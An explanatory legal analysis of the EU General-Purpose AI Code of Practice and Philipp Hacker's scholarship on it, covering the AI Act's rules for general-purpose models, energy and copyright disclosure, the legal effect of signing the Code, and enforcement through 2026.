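# Philipp Hacker's legal analysis of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

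## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the making of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. It accompanies the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act puts binding duties on the developers of these models but leaves much of the detail open. Developers that follow the Code can cite this as evidence that they comply with the Act.

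Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, has written about both the Act and the Code, mostly with co-authors. Whether a criticism concerns the Code or the Act itself matters, because companies that decline to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. He has criticized both.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. It would have banned a few practices and imposed heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, while most other uses would have carried few duties or none. Models with no fixed use did not fit this scheme well, and the gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend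 the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, while the European Parliament preferred separate duties for "foundation models".

In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated an informal paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for general-purpose models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then appeared in the final negotiations between the EU institutions. Those talks left no public record, so the link to the three governments' paper is a plausible inference.

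The outcome was Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to take effect later, in stages.

### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 covers every provider, which is the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

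- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or to national authorities;
- give downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on the model, enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
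- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, with a way to detect and respect the opt-outs of rightsholders;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

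The second tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55 (reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

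Article 51 of the AI Act sets out which general-purpose models are classified as having systemic risk. The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Capability is hard to measure, so under the article's second paragraph a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion floating-point operations) in total. Each operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

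Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider can contest this presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, sets out the procedure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must revise the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it misleading. Article 52, reproduced on Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* page, requires providers to notify the Commission themselves within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

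In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) write that many large language models already on the market exceed the threshold. They add that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and computing efficiency had cast doubt on this way of classifying models before anyone had properly applied it.

The chapter's other two articles are more procedural. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 56 covers codes of practice. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means.

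### Drafting the Code

Article 56 gave the drafters until 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, to finish the Code. The AI Office called for participants and opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024, shortly before the Act took effect. The consultation drew 427 responses before it closed on 18 September, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September.

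Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office chose them but did not pay them. Most held posts outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal, and only those in charge of copyright were lawyers. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the other three on different parts of systemic risk. The European Commission counts over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in the whole process.

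Those totals are a poor measure of who had influence. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants met the chairs live mostly in four plenaries where few could speak, unless they asked for a separate meeting. Article 56 partly justifies this difference, since it invites providers to "participate" and everyone else to "support the process". Unlike the committees that write harmonised standards, the chairs did not have to find consensus. They could include rules that most participants disliked, and did so in parts of the Code.

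The Code's length and structure changed over three drafts. The first, of 14 November 2024, ran to 36 pages. The second, of 19 December, was nearly twice as long and had a new structure of commitments, measures and performance indicators. The third, of 11 March 2025, was split into four documents, and sixteen of its eighteen commitments concerned only models with systemic risk. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. On 1 August, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published assessments that the Code was adequate. The duties it explains began to apply the next day.

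The AI Office itself wrote the template for the public summary of training content, outside the Code's drafting process, after showing participants its preliminary ideas once. Every provider must fill in the template, including those that don't sign the Code.

### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter specifies what providers should document under Article 53. Its main tool is a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The Copyright chapter sets out what a provider's copyright policy should contain, mainly how its web crawlers (programs that collect pages for training) should treat protected material and how rightsholders can complain.

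The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the second tier. A provider writes a framework for managing systemic risk, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and checks the model against that level before and after release. If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators, a provision that the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola called controversial in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

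Providers can sign the whole Code or, in practice, parts of it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

### From duties to enforcement, and the 2026 amendment

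Since 2 August 2025, any provider that brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to comply with the Act. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) explains the consequences of that change.

Six days earlier, an amendment to the Act had entered into force. The Commission had proposed the amendment, whose official short name is "Digital Omnibus on AI", on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and Council signed the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

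The amendment mainly delayed the rules on high-risk systems. It moved the rules for sensitive fields such as employment and law enforcement back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, back a year, to 2 August 2028. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes the amendment to missing technical standards and difficulty setting up national authorities. The amendment also added two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026, and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. The Commission had proposed that the Office supervise AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

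The amendment left the core rules for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks each passage that the amendment added or altered, and Articles 51 and 53 have no such marks. Hacker's 2024 and 2025 writing on those two articles therefore still concerns the law in force. No harmonised standard has replaced the Code, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

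### Hacker and his relevant works

Hacker has held the Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at Viadrina since September 2020, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He often works with computer scientists, which shows in the papers on energy. He also advises the institutions he criticises, and co-chaired a working group on AI liability for the European Parliament in 2024–25. His profile at the European New School of Digital Studies, the part of Viadrina that houses his chair, lists him as a current member of two Commission bodies, the AI Act Advisory Forum and the Frontier AI Initiative Expert Forum.

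These are the works relevant to the Code, in order of date. Those from 2024 or earlier predate the final Code, so they can be evidence of Hacker's views on the Act but not on the final Code.

- *Sustainable AI Regulation*, by Hacker (2023), a preprint that the *Common Market Law Review* published in 2024, tries to bring AI's climate effects and water consumption into technology law.
- *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024), which Hacker wrote with Nicolas Alder, Kai Ebert and Ralf Herbrich, examines the Act's climate-related disclosure rules.
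- *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), by the same four authors, extends the analysis to data centres and makes twelve policy proposals.
- *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, by Hacker (2024), a December study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, looks at how the Act fits with other digital laws and with the rules for finance, medicine and cars.
- A 2025 paper with Matthias Holweg takes up fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on more specific data, and the duties of companies that modify someone else's model.
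- *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, with Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, came out as a preprint in September 2025 and at the FAccT conference in June 2026. It compares the Act's idea of systemic risk with the one in the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.
- The white paper "Simplifying European AI Regulation", with Robert Kilian and Jana Costas, followed in October 2025. A month later the same three authors built on it in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung that draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The German AI Association supported the study, which includes a short section on reviewing the Code.

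## Energy disclosure and copyright, from the 2024 papers to the final Code

Hacker's work and the Code can be compared most closely on energy. In 2024 he and his co-authors listed what the Act's energy rules lacked, and over the following months the Code's drafters turned those rules into a form for providers to fill in. Alder and colleagues submitted their paper on 28 August 2024, while the AI Office's consultation on the Code was still open. It is unknown whether the drafters used it.

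### What the Act requires on energy

The energy rule for general-purpose models is one line in Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. In the adopted text (European Union, 2024), the list includes the computation used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computation used.

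Only authorities see these figures, and they must keep them confidential. Annex XII, which lists the information downstream providers receive, does not mention energy. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, document the computing resources they use but not the energy, so even the authorities have to estimate it.

Hacker and his co-authors read "energy consumption of the model" as covering development but not inference (running the finished model to answer requests), although the phrase looks broad enough to cover a model's whole life. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Hacker co-wrote, bases this reading on the wording of the relevant paragraph, which concerns the "process for development".

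If they are right, the omission is large. A single answer takes little energy, but popular models produce many. In 2024, Ebert and colleagues cited measurements of BLOOM, a family of open language models, in which 200 to 500 million answers used as much energy as the initial training, depending on the model's size. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to an estimate in the 2026 paper. At BLOOM's ratio, answering them would use more energy than the initial training within five hours, though the ratio for a much larger model could be quite different.

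Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer, have raised energy consumption further. The AI Energy Score project, which tests models on standard tasks and identical hardware, found that reasoning models used on average 30 times more energy than models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times more than their own base models. The conclusion of Ebert and colleagues' 2026 paper gives only that higher range, which makes the typical case look worse than it is.

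### What the 2024 papers proposed

To cover inference, both papers propose reinterpreting Annex XII, under which downstream providers must be told what technical means they need to build the model into a product. Alder and colleagues argue that this should include hardware requirements, from which a downstream provider could estimate the energy per answer. Ebert and colleagues add that companies using the model should report how many answers it gave, for example as a monthly total. Multiplying that number by the energy per answer gives total consumption. Both papers express doubt that courts and companies would accept this reading, so they also call for the Commission to add inference to both annexes by delegated act, a rule it can issue under powers in the Act.

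The authors also wanted a standard way of measuring energy use. A meter on the whole data centre includes cooling, so its reading depends on the building's efficiency as well as the model's. Sensors on the chips leave out the rest of the server. The authors preferred the total for all the servers involved, alongside a separate figure for the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total energy use to that of its computing equipment. The world average in 2023 was 1.58, so 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) at the servers would mean about 1,580 MWh in all. Under the authors' proposal, providers would estimate only when they could not measure, by multiplying the hours of chip use by the manufacturer's stated peak power. This usually gives too high a figure, so providers would have a reason to measure.

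Water use was another gap in disclosure. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires most data centres in the EU to report their water use, but not for each AI model, and it does not cover computing outside the EU. The papers propose that model providers report water use, and that companies using AI report the emissions their applications cause, for instance in oil and gas exploration. They also propose making all climate-related figures public, and argue that aggregate server-level figures reveal no trade secrets.

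They would also have revoked the exemption for open-source models and excused fine-tuning below a minimum amount of computation. Fine-tuning can use significant energy. Fine-tuning one version of BLOOM took about 7,600 kilowatt-hours, or 15% of the energy used in the original training.

Ebert and colleagues also looked beyond disclosure. They read the Act's duty to assess systemic risks as covering environmental harm, and suggested that AI companies might have to create new renewable energy sources to offset their extra demand. Two more of their long-term ideas come from Hacker's *Sustainable AI Regulation*: keeping training and some leisure uses of AI outside peak electricity hours, and giving large AI companies tradable energy budgets, modeled on the EU's emissions trading system. They also cite that article for "sustainability by design", a duty to limit climate effects while developing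 a technology, much as data protection law already requires for privacy.

### The energy entries in the Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the final Form. In its energy section, the provider gives the energy used for training, in MWh, and the computation, in FLOP, that the model needs for a benchmark task such as generating 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The provider also describes its method for each figure.

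| What the 2024 papers wanted | What the final Form contains |
|---|---|
| Energy use in inference, per answer and in total | Computation for a benchmark task; no energy figure and no number of requests |
| Measurement across all servers, with PUE as a separate figure | A method of the provider's choice; no entry for PUE |
| Estimates only where measurement is impossible | Measurement or estimate; "N/A" if a supplier's missing data makes an estimate impossible, with a note of what is missing |
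| Water use | No entry |
| Emissions from applications, reported by the companies that use AI | No entry |
| Hardware information for downstream providers | A description of the hardware, or "N/A" where it does not apply |
| Public access | Encouragement to consider publishing |
| No open-source exemption | Exemption kept |
| A minimum computation threshold for fine-tuning | No threshold; the duties of a company that becomes the provider of a modified model cover only its modification |

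The inference entry is the main gain. A footnote in the Form counts inference as part of the "energy consumption of the model", whereas Hacker and his co-authors read that phrase as excluding it. According to the footnote, the entry is in FLOP because energy use depends on more than the model, and the provider reports only what depends on the model alone. That is defensible, but the figure is hard to convert into electricity use. Providers also choose their own benchmark tasks until the Commission sets a method, so their figures may not be comparable.

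Ebert and colleagues (2026) call the entry a crucial addition but doubt its legal basis. A provider that thinks the entry goes beyond the Act can leave the Code and show compliance by other means. Ebert and colleagues want inference figures, but the more narrowly they read Annex XI, the easier it is for a provider to refuse to disclose them. xAI, which did not sign the Transparency chapter, could already use this argument.

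The Form is less useful for the hardware route. It gives downstream providers a description of the hardware they need, which is close to what they would receive under the 2024 reinterpretation. But a provider may enter "N/A" for a model that it offers through an API, where customers send requests to the provider's own servers. The route therefore works for models that customers run themselves, but not for many of the most heavily used commercial models.

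The AI Office receives enough information to check a provider's estimate of the energy used for training, because another part of the Form requires the number of days of chip use, by type of chip. If a provider reports 400,000 chip-days on a chip with a peak power of 0.4 kilowatts, the chips cannot have used more than 3,840 MWh. National authorities cannot do this calculation because they receive only a broad range for the training time.

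The energy entry does not define "training", however, and final training runs can be a small share of a developer's computing. The 2026 paper cites an estimate that they took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%.

### The open-source exemption

The Code's documentation commitment has the same open-source exemption as Article 53(2). A company can therefore sign the Code and release an open model below the systemic-risk tier without reporting any energy figure for it. The information it must publish to qualify for the exemption does not show how much electricity the training used. Alder and colleagues saw no convincing reason for the exemption.

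In their October 2025 white paper, Hacker and colleagues asked for less, proposing to keep the exemption for small and medium-sized firms and end it for larger ones. This fits the paper's general concern about compliance costs for small firms. They also argued, on grounds unrelated to climate, that a company building a high-risk system on an open model needs the model's documentation to meet its own duties. One legal technology firm told them that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained.

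The gap is narrowed by the exemption's normal limit of 10^25 FLOP, which means the energy rule already covers the largest training runs. Inference energy is also easier to study in open models, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and meter the electricity. However, outsiders cannot measure training energy afterwards. The white paper's proposal would matter most for models that large companies train below the threshold.

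The 2026 amendment left Article 53(2) as it was, so large companies still have the exemption too.

### Whether disclosure reduces environmental harm

Hacker's co-authored papers argue for disclosure because regulators and researchers need the figures, and because publishing them would change behaviour through market pressure and reputation. The first claim is better supported by evidence than the second.

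Outsiders cannot produce reliable figures on their own. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (2026) reports that Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan compared AI footprint calculators using controlled inputs. For the same model, the highest energy estimate was 58 times the lowest. They concluded that the calculators are unlikely to make up for missing company data, because nobody can validate the estimates.

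Voluntary figures are also hard to use. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a median text prompt to its Gemini model, while outside researchers put a medium-length GPT-5 prompt at 18 Wh. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this 75-fold difference comes from the models and how much from the methods and the choice of prompt.

In their 2026 paper, Ebert and colleagues cite two studies of energy labels for household goods as evidence that labels inform consumers and encourage them to buy more efficient appliances. They propose a similar star rating on the opening pages of AI services. One weakness of the comparison is that refrigerator owners pay for the electricity their appliance uses, whereas many chatbot users pay a flat fee or nothing, so choosing an efficient model saves them no money. Business customers who pay by volume are a closer match, provided that prices follow energy use.

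Even an effective label might not lower total energy consumption. Efficient models are cheaper to run, and lower costs can increase use so much that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. The same paper gives the example of Google, where a search in 2009 took about 0.3 Wh, more than a Gemini prompt takes now. The number of searches has since grown from 792 billion a year to about 5 trillion. If every search used Gemini, total energy use would be about five times the 2009 level (the paper's figure is six times).

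AI-specific rules may also address the wrong problem. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) concludes that the AI Act and other EU transparency rules encourage better practice but do not correct the market failures behind AI's environmental footprint. Hacker's position is similar. Alder and colleagues called reporting "only a first step", to be followed by renewable energy targets and perhaps tradable caps on energy and water.

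In 2026, Ebert and colleagues nevertheless ask for much more disclosure than the 2024 papers did. They would amend Article 53 and its annexes to make providers publish the energy and water used in inference, annual totals, the number of requests and the regions where computing takes place. Annual totals would show the kind of growth that Google's per-search figure leaves out. Ebert and colleagues would also give users the right to turn off generative features they do not need and to choose the most efficient model in a family. Reasoning would be off by default, which would work even on people who ignore labels.

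The paper rejects the objection that such figures would expose trade secrets. It argues that too many factors affect energy use for a competitor to infer a company's hardware or software from it. This is plausible for energy use, but it does not resolve the objection for request numbers, which the paper concedes providers may consider commercially sensitive.

The Commission may still standardise the measurements. In April 2026, Nemko Digital's *EU Consultation on AI Energy Consumption Signals New Era of Transparency* reported that the Commission was consulting industry on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and that a label might follow. If the Commission then adopted a delegated act on measurement, providers could no longer choose their own methods for the Form.

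### The Copyright chapter

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Much of the Code's Copyright chapter sets out how signatories are to meet these two conditions.

Signatories' web crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to skip, and other machine-readable opt-outs that standards bodies have adopted or rightsholders widely use. The Commission has consulted on which further opt-out methods signatories should have to follow, according to the law firm CMS.

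Signatories commit to proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, and they prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation replaces the prohibition. Signatories also name a contact for rightsholders and deal with complaints within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded. Following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which the courts decide.

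Critics attacked the drafts from opposite directions. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and wider access to knowledge, objected in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) that the third draft had toned down the copyright chapter's ambitions and narrowed its scope. The final measures on lawful access and opt-outs still cover only crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. They do not apply when a signatory trains on material that third parties have scraped, although the law still does.

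Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank in Brussels, called the same draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", though it accepted the rules against pirated sources and direct reproduction. In its later, milder analysis of the final Code, *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind*, Bruegel said the changes would keep AI growing for now but create new problems.

Hacker has no known position on the chapter's individual measures, but he has written about the copyright law behind them. In *AI in EU Law*, Hacker (2026) examines the text and data mining exceptions and two November 2025 rulings that he calls divergent. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held, under British law, that an image model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the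 pictures used to train it. The disagreement matters for the Code's output safeguards because, if the Munich court is right, a provider that stops its model from outputting song lyrics may still infringe copyright by keeping them in the model.

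## What signing the Code does in law, and what Hacker would add to the Act

A provider can follow the Code's Copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case. Whether following the Code protects it under the AI Act is a separate question, on which Hacker's only known statement goes further than the Act.

In section 6.2 of their paper on systemic risk, Hacker and colleagues write that providers who sign the Code and abide by it "benefit from a presumption of conformity" with the parts of the Act it covers. They cite no article to support this. Such a presumption means the law treats a provider as compliant unless the regulator shows otherwise. Without it, the provider has to show that it complies, and the regulator can find its evidence insufficient.

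### What Articles 53 and 55 grant

Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance". The article's next sentence gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers their obligations. Article 55(2) uses the same wording for models with systemic risk.

The Act's text therefore supports a narrower reading than Hacker and his co-authors give it. In adjacent sentences, lawmakers used a stronger phrase for standards than for codes, which is unlikely to be an oversight. Article 40, the Act's general rule on harmonised standards, also gives the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that meet a standard, and the Act has no equivalent rule for codes. Under the Code's own list of objectives, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

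The legal scholar Martin Ebers read the same provisions more generously in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Writing while the Code was still in draft, he argued that it would carry a presumption of conformity once the Commission adopted it by implementing act, a binding measure for carrying out an existing law. The sentences he cites concern harmonised standards, so they give this reading little support. The Code also took effect through the adequacy assessments of August 2025 rather than an implementing act, so even on Ebers's reading signatories did not gain a presumption.

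Those assessments may not have been enough even for the weaker effect, because the last sentence of Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, and Article 56(6) uses "approve" only for implementing acts. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a positive assessment as sufficient. That is probably right, because otherwise signatories could rely on a code only after the Commission had also given it "general validity" throughout the EU, which is a much bigger step.

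Hacker is not known to have defended the presumption claim more fully. In their November 2025 study, Hacker and colleagues discuss the presumption in the chapter on technical standards and base it on Article 40, but they do not repeat the claim in their short passage on the Code. The earlier sentence may be a loose description of the practical advantages of signing, which are real.

### What signatories gain in practice

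The Commission has said it will generally trust signatories more and focus on checking whether they keep their commitments. Companies that do not sign must report their alternative measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

Signing can also reduce a fine. The maximum is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify how much they should reduce it. A company that signed but ignored its commitments could expect little reduction.

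Hacker and colleagues also point to a commercial benefit. Business customers often ask AI suppliers for background documents before they buy, and a provider can reuse what it has prepared under the Code.

Article 56(7) provides for partial signature in only one case, where a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limits itself to the Article 53 obligations. xAI did the reverse when it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission accepted this, and under its guidelines, a provider that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that chapter only. A court challenge is unlikely, since partial signing suits the providers and the Commission allows it.

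The Code is already three codes in effect, and Hacker and colleagues would formally split it. They expect the transparency rules to settle fairly soon and the safety rules to need frequent revision as threats and capabilities change, so separate codes could follow different timetables. Splitting the Code would also make it easier for a company to sign only the chapters it finds convenient, a drawback the study does not discuss.

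"General validity" is the least certain of the Code's possible effects. Article 56(6), as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to confer it by implementing act but does not define it. It might mean that every provider, including those that have not signed, would have to comply with the Act by following the Code. That would make the voluntary Code compulsory, which fits poorly with Article 53(4), because that provision allows providers to comply by other adequate means, without exception.

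### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Ebers objected mainly that the third draft created new duties when its only purpose was to clarify existing ones. The draft required outside evaluators to assess models with systemic risk before release, whereas Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who does it. The draft also asked providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers that obeyed robots.txt had collected the protected content in their data, and required them to limit infringing output from other companies' products built on their models. Ebers found no basis for either copyright measure in the AI Act or the copyright directive. An implementing act may not amend or supplement the law it implements, so in Ebers's view the Commission would exceed its powers by approving the draft unchanged.

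The final Code addressed part of this objection. It dropped the check on content collected by others and allowed exceptions to outside evaluation, such as when a provider has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. It kept the measures against infringing output.

The general reply is that signing is voluntary, and a code may ask for more than the legal minimum if companies remain free to meet that minimum in another way. The reply on evaluators is more specific. Article 55 requires methods that reflect "the state of the art", and recital 114 mentions independent external testing as one option, so experts can reasonably conclude that good evaluation now includes outsiders.

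These replies hold only if providers can use the alternative route in practice. If the AI Office measures every provider against the Code's content, a company that declines to sign must still meet the Code's standard, even though it never committed to it. Whether that is happening depends on how the Office enforces the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

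The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from them that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is a paraphrase, not the Office's wording, and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. If the paraphrase is accurate, it supports Ebers's worry, because non-signatories must comply with the Act, not with the Code's chapters.

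There is less evidence that the Office chose which companies to question based on whether they had signed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the selection in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about protecting their models from theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring use after release. It did not ask others, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. It sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had either not published the summary of their training data or not answered informal enquiries. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether non-signatories received more requests, as the Commission had said they might.

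Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for further details after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

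By late November, however, the Commission had reportedly gone no further than requesting information. Uuk reports that an open letter to the European Council, made up of the member states' leaders, urged them to ensure that evaluations follow and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signers, who included two members of the European Parliament, also wanted the EU to verify what providers declare about themselves. For a signatory of the Code, that would mean checking its conduct as well as its paperwork.

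The Commission has begun to interpret the Code's wording much as lawyers interpret a statute. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It then turns the result into a detailed checklist. This gives signatories more certainty about what they have promised but does not change the Code's legal status.

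### The case for rules in the statute

In their October 2025 white paper, Hacker and colleagues argue that some questions need an answer in the Act itself. Their main example is a company that modifies someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines cover this case, but courts may set them aside, so relying on them to plan products is a legal risk.

The argument is sound, though the risk is smaller than it may seem. The Commission alone enforces the rules for model providers, and under settled EU case law it cannot depart from its own guidelines without good reason. A company that follows the guidelines is therefore fairly safe from the Commission, but not from a court that reads the Act differently, for example in a customer's claim for damages. Legislation also has the drawback of being slow to change. The 2026 amendment took almost eight months from proposal to signature, even though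 deadlines were approaching.

The white paper's empirical part draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and an October workshop with 15 stakeholders. The interviews lasted 38 to 55 minutes, and one participant answered in writing. The researchers used purposive sampling, picking participants for their different positions rather than at random. The sample included civil society groups and companies of various sizes in fields such as banking, health care, manufacturing and law. Two researchers coded the transcripts, grouping statements into themes that emerged from the material, and checked that their coding agreed.

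This method is good at finding problems and showing how they arise, but it cannot show how common they are. The finding of "broad support" for the Act's aims therefore applies to the participants, not to European business in general. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work and, according to the full study's preface, gave the project access to its networks, which may have skewed the sample towards its members and contacts. The white paper quotes SAP, BMW and N26 by name but none of the large American model developers, which would bear much of the cost of the proposals. According to one of its footnotes, the recommendations reflect the authors' judgement and sometimes go beyond the interviews or diverge from them.

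### A duty to cooperate with downstream providers

Suppose a small firm builds a hiring tool on a large company's language model. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to document its data, accuracy and risks. The model's developer holds much of that information.

Article 25(2) covers a similar situation, in which a company rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, and so becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and technical access. But this duty applies only to providers of AI systems, not to providers of models. Hacker and colleagues trace the gap to the negotiations, where Parliament's version included model providers but they were left out when the rules on general-purpose models moved to a separate chapter.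 Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, including model developers. A large developer can use its bargaining power to offer poor terms or refuse to sign, and if it breaks the agreement, the small firm has only a contract claim, possibly in a foreign court.

The authors would extend Article 25(2) to model providers whenever others build their models into high-risk systems. A developer would have to supply:

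- documentation good enough to assess compliance with the Act's rules on data and accuracy;
- information on the training data that matters for detecting bias;
- known limitations and ways in which the model fails;
- reasonable access for testing.

The two versions differ on enforcement. The white paper calls the existing duty "a robust enforcement mechanism" because breaching it violates the Act itself. The full study adds that a breach carries no fine under Article 99(4), citing a legal commentary, and proposes a fine for breaches of Article 25(2) to (4).

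The gap is real but narrower than the white paper suggests when it reports that small firms have "no effective legal recourse". Article 53 already requires model providers to give downstream providers the information they need to meet their own duties. Signatories to the Transparency chapter also agree to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. The proposal would add most on technical access, which these rules do not cover, and on open-source models below the systemic-risk tier, which are exempt from the documentation duties.

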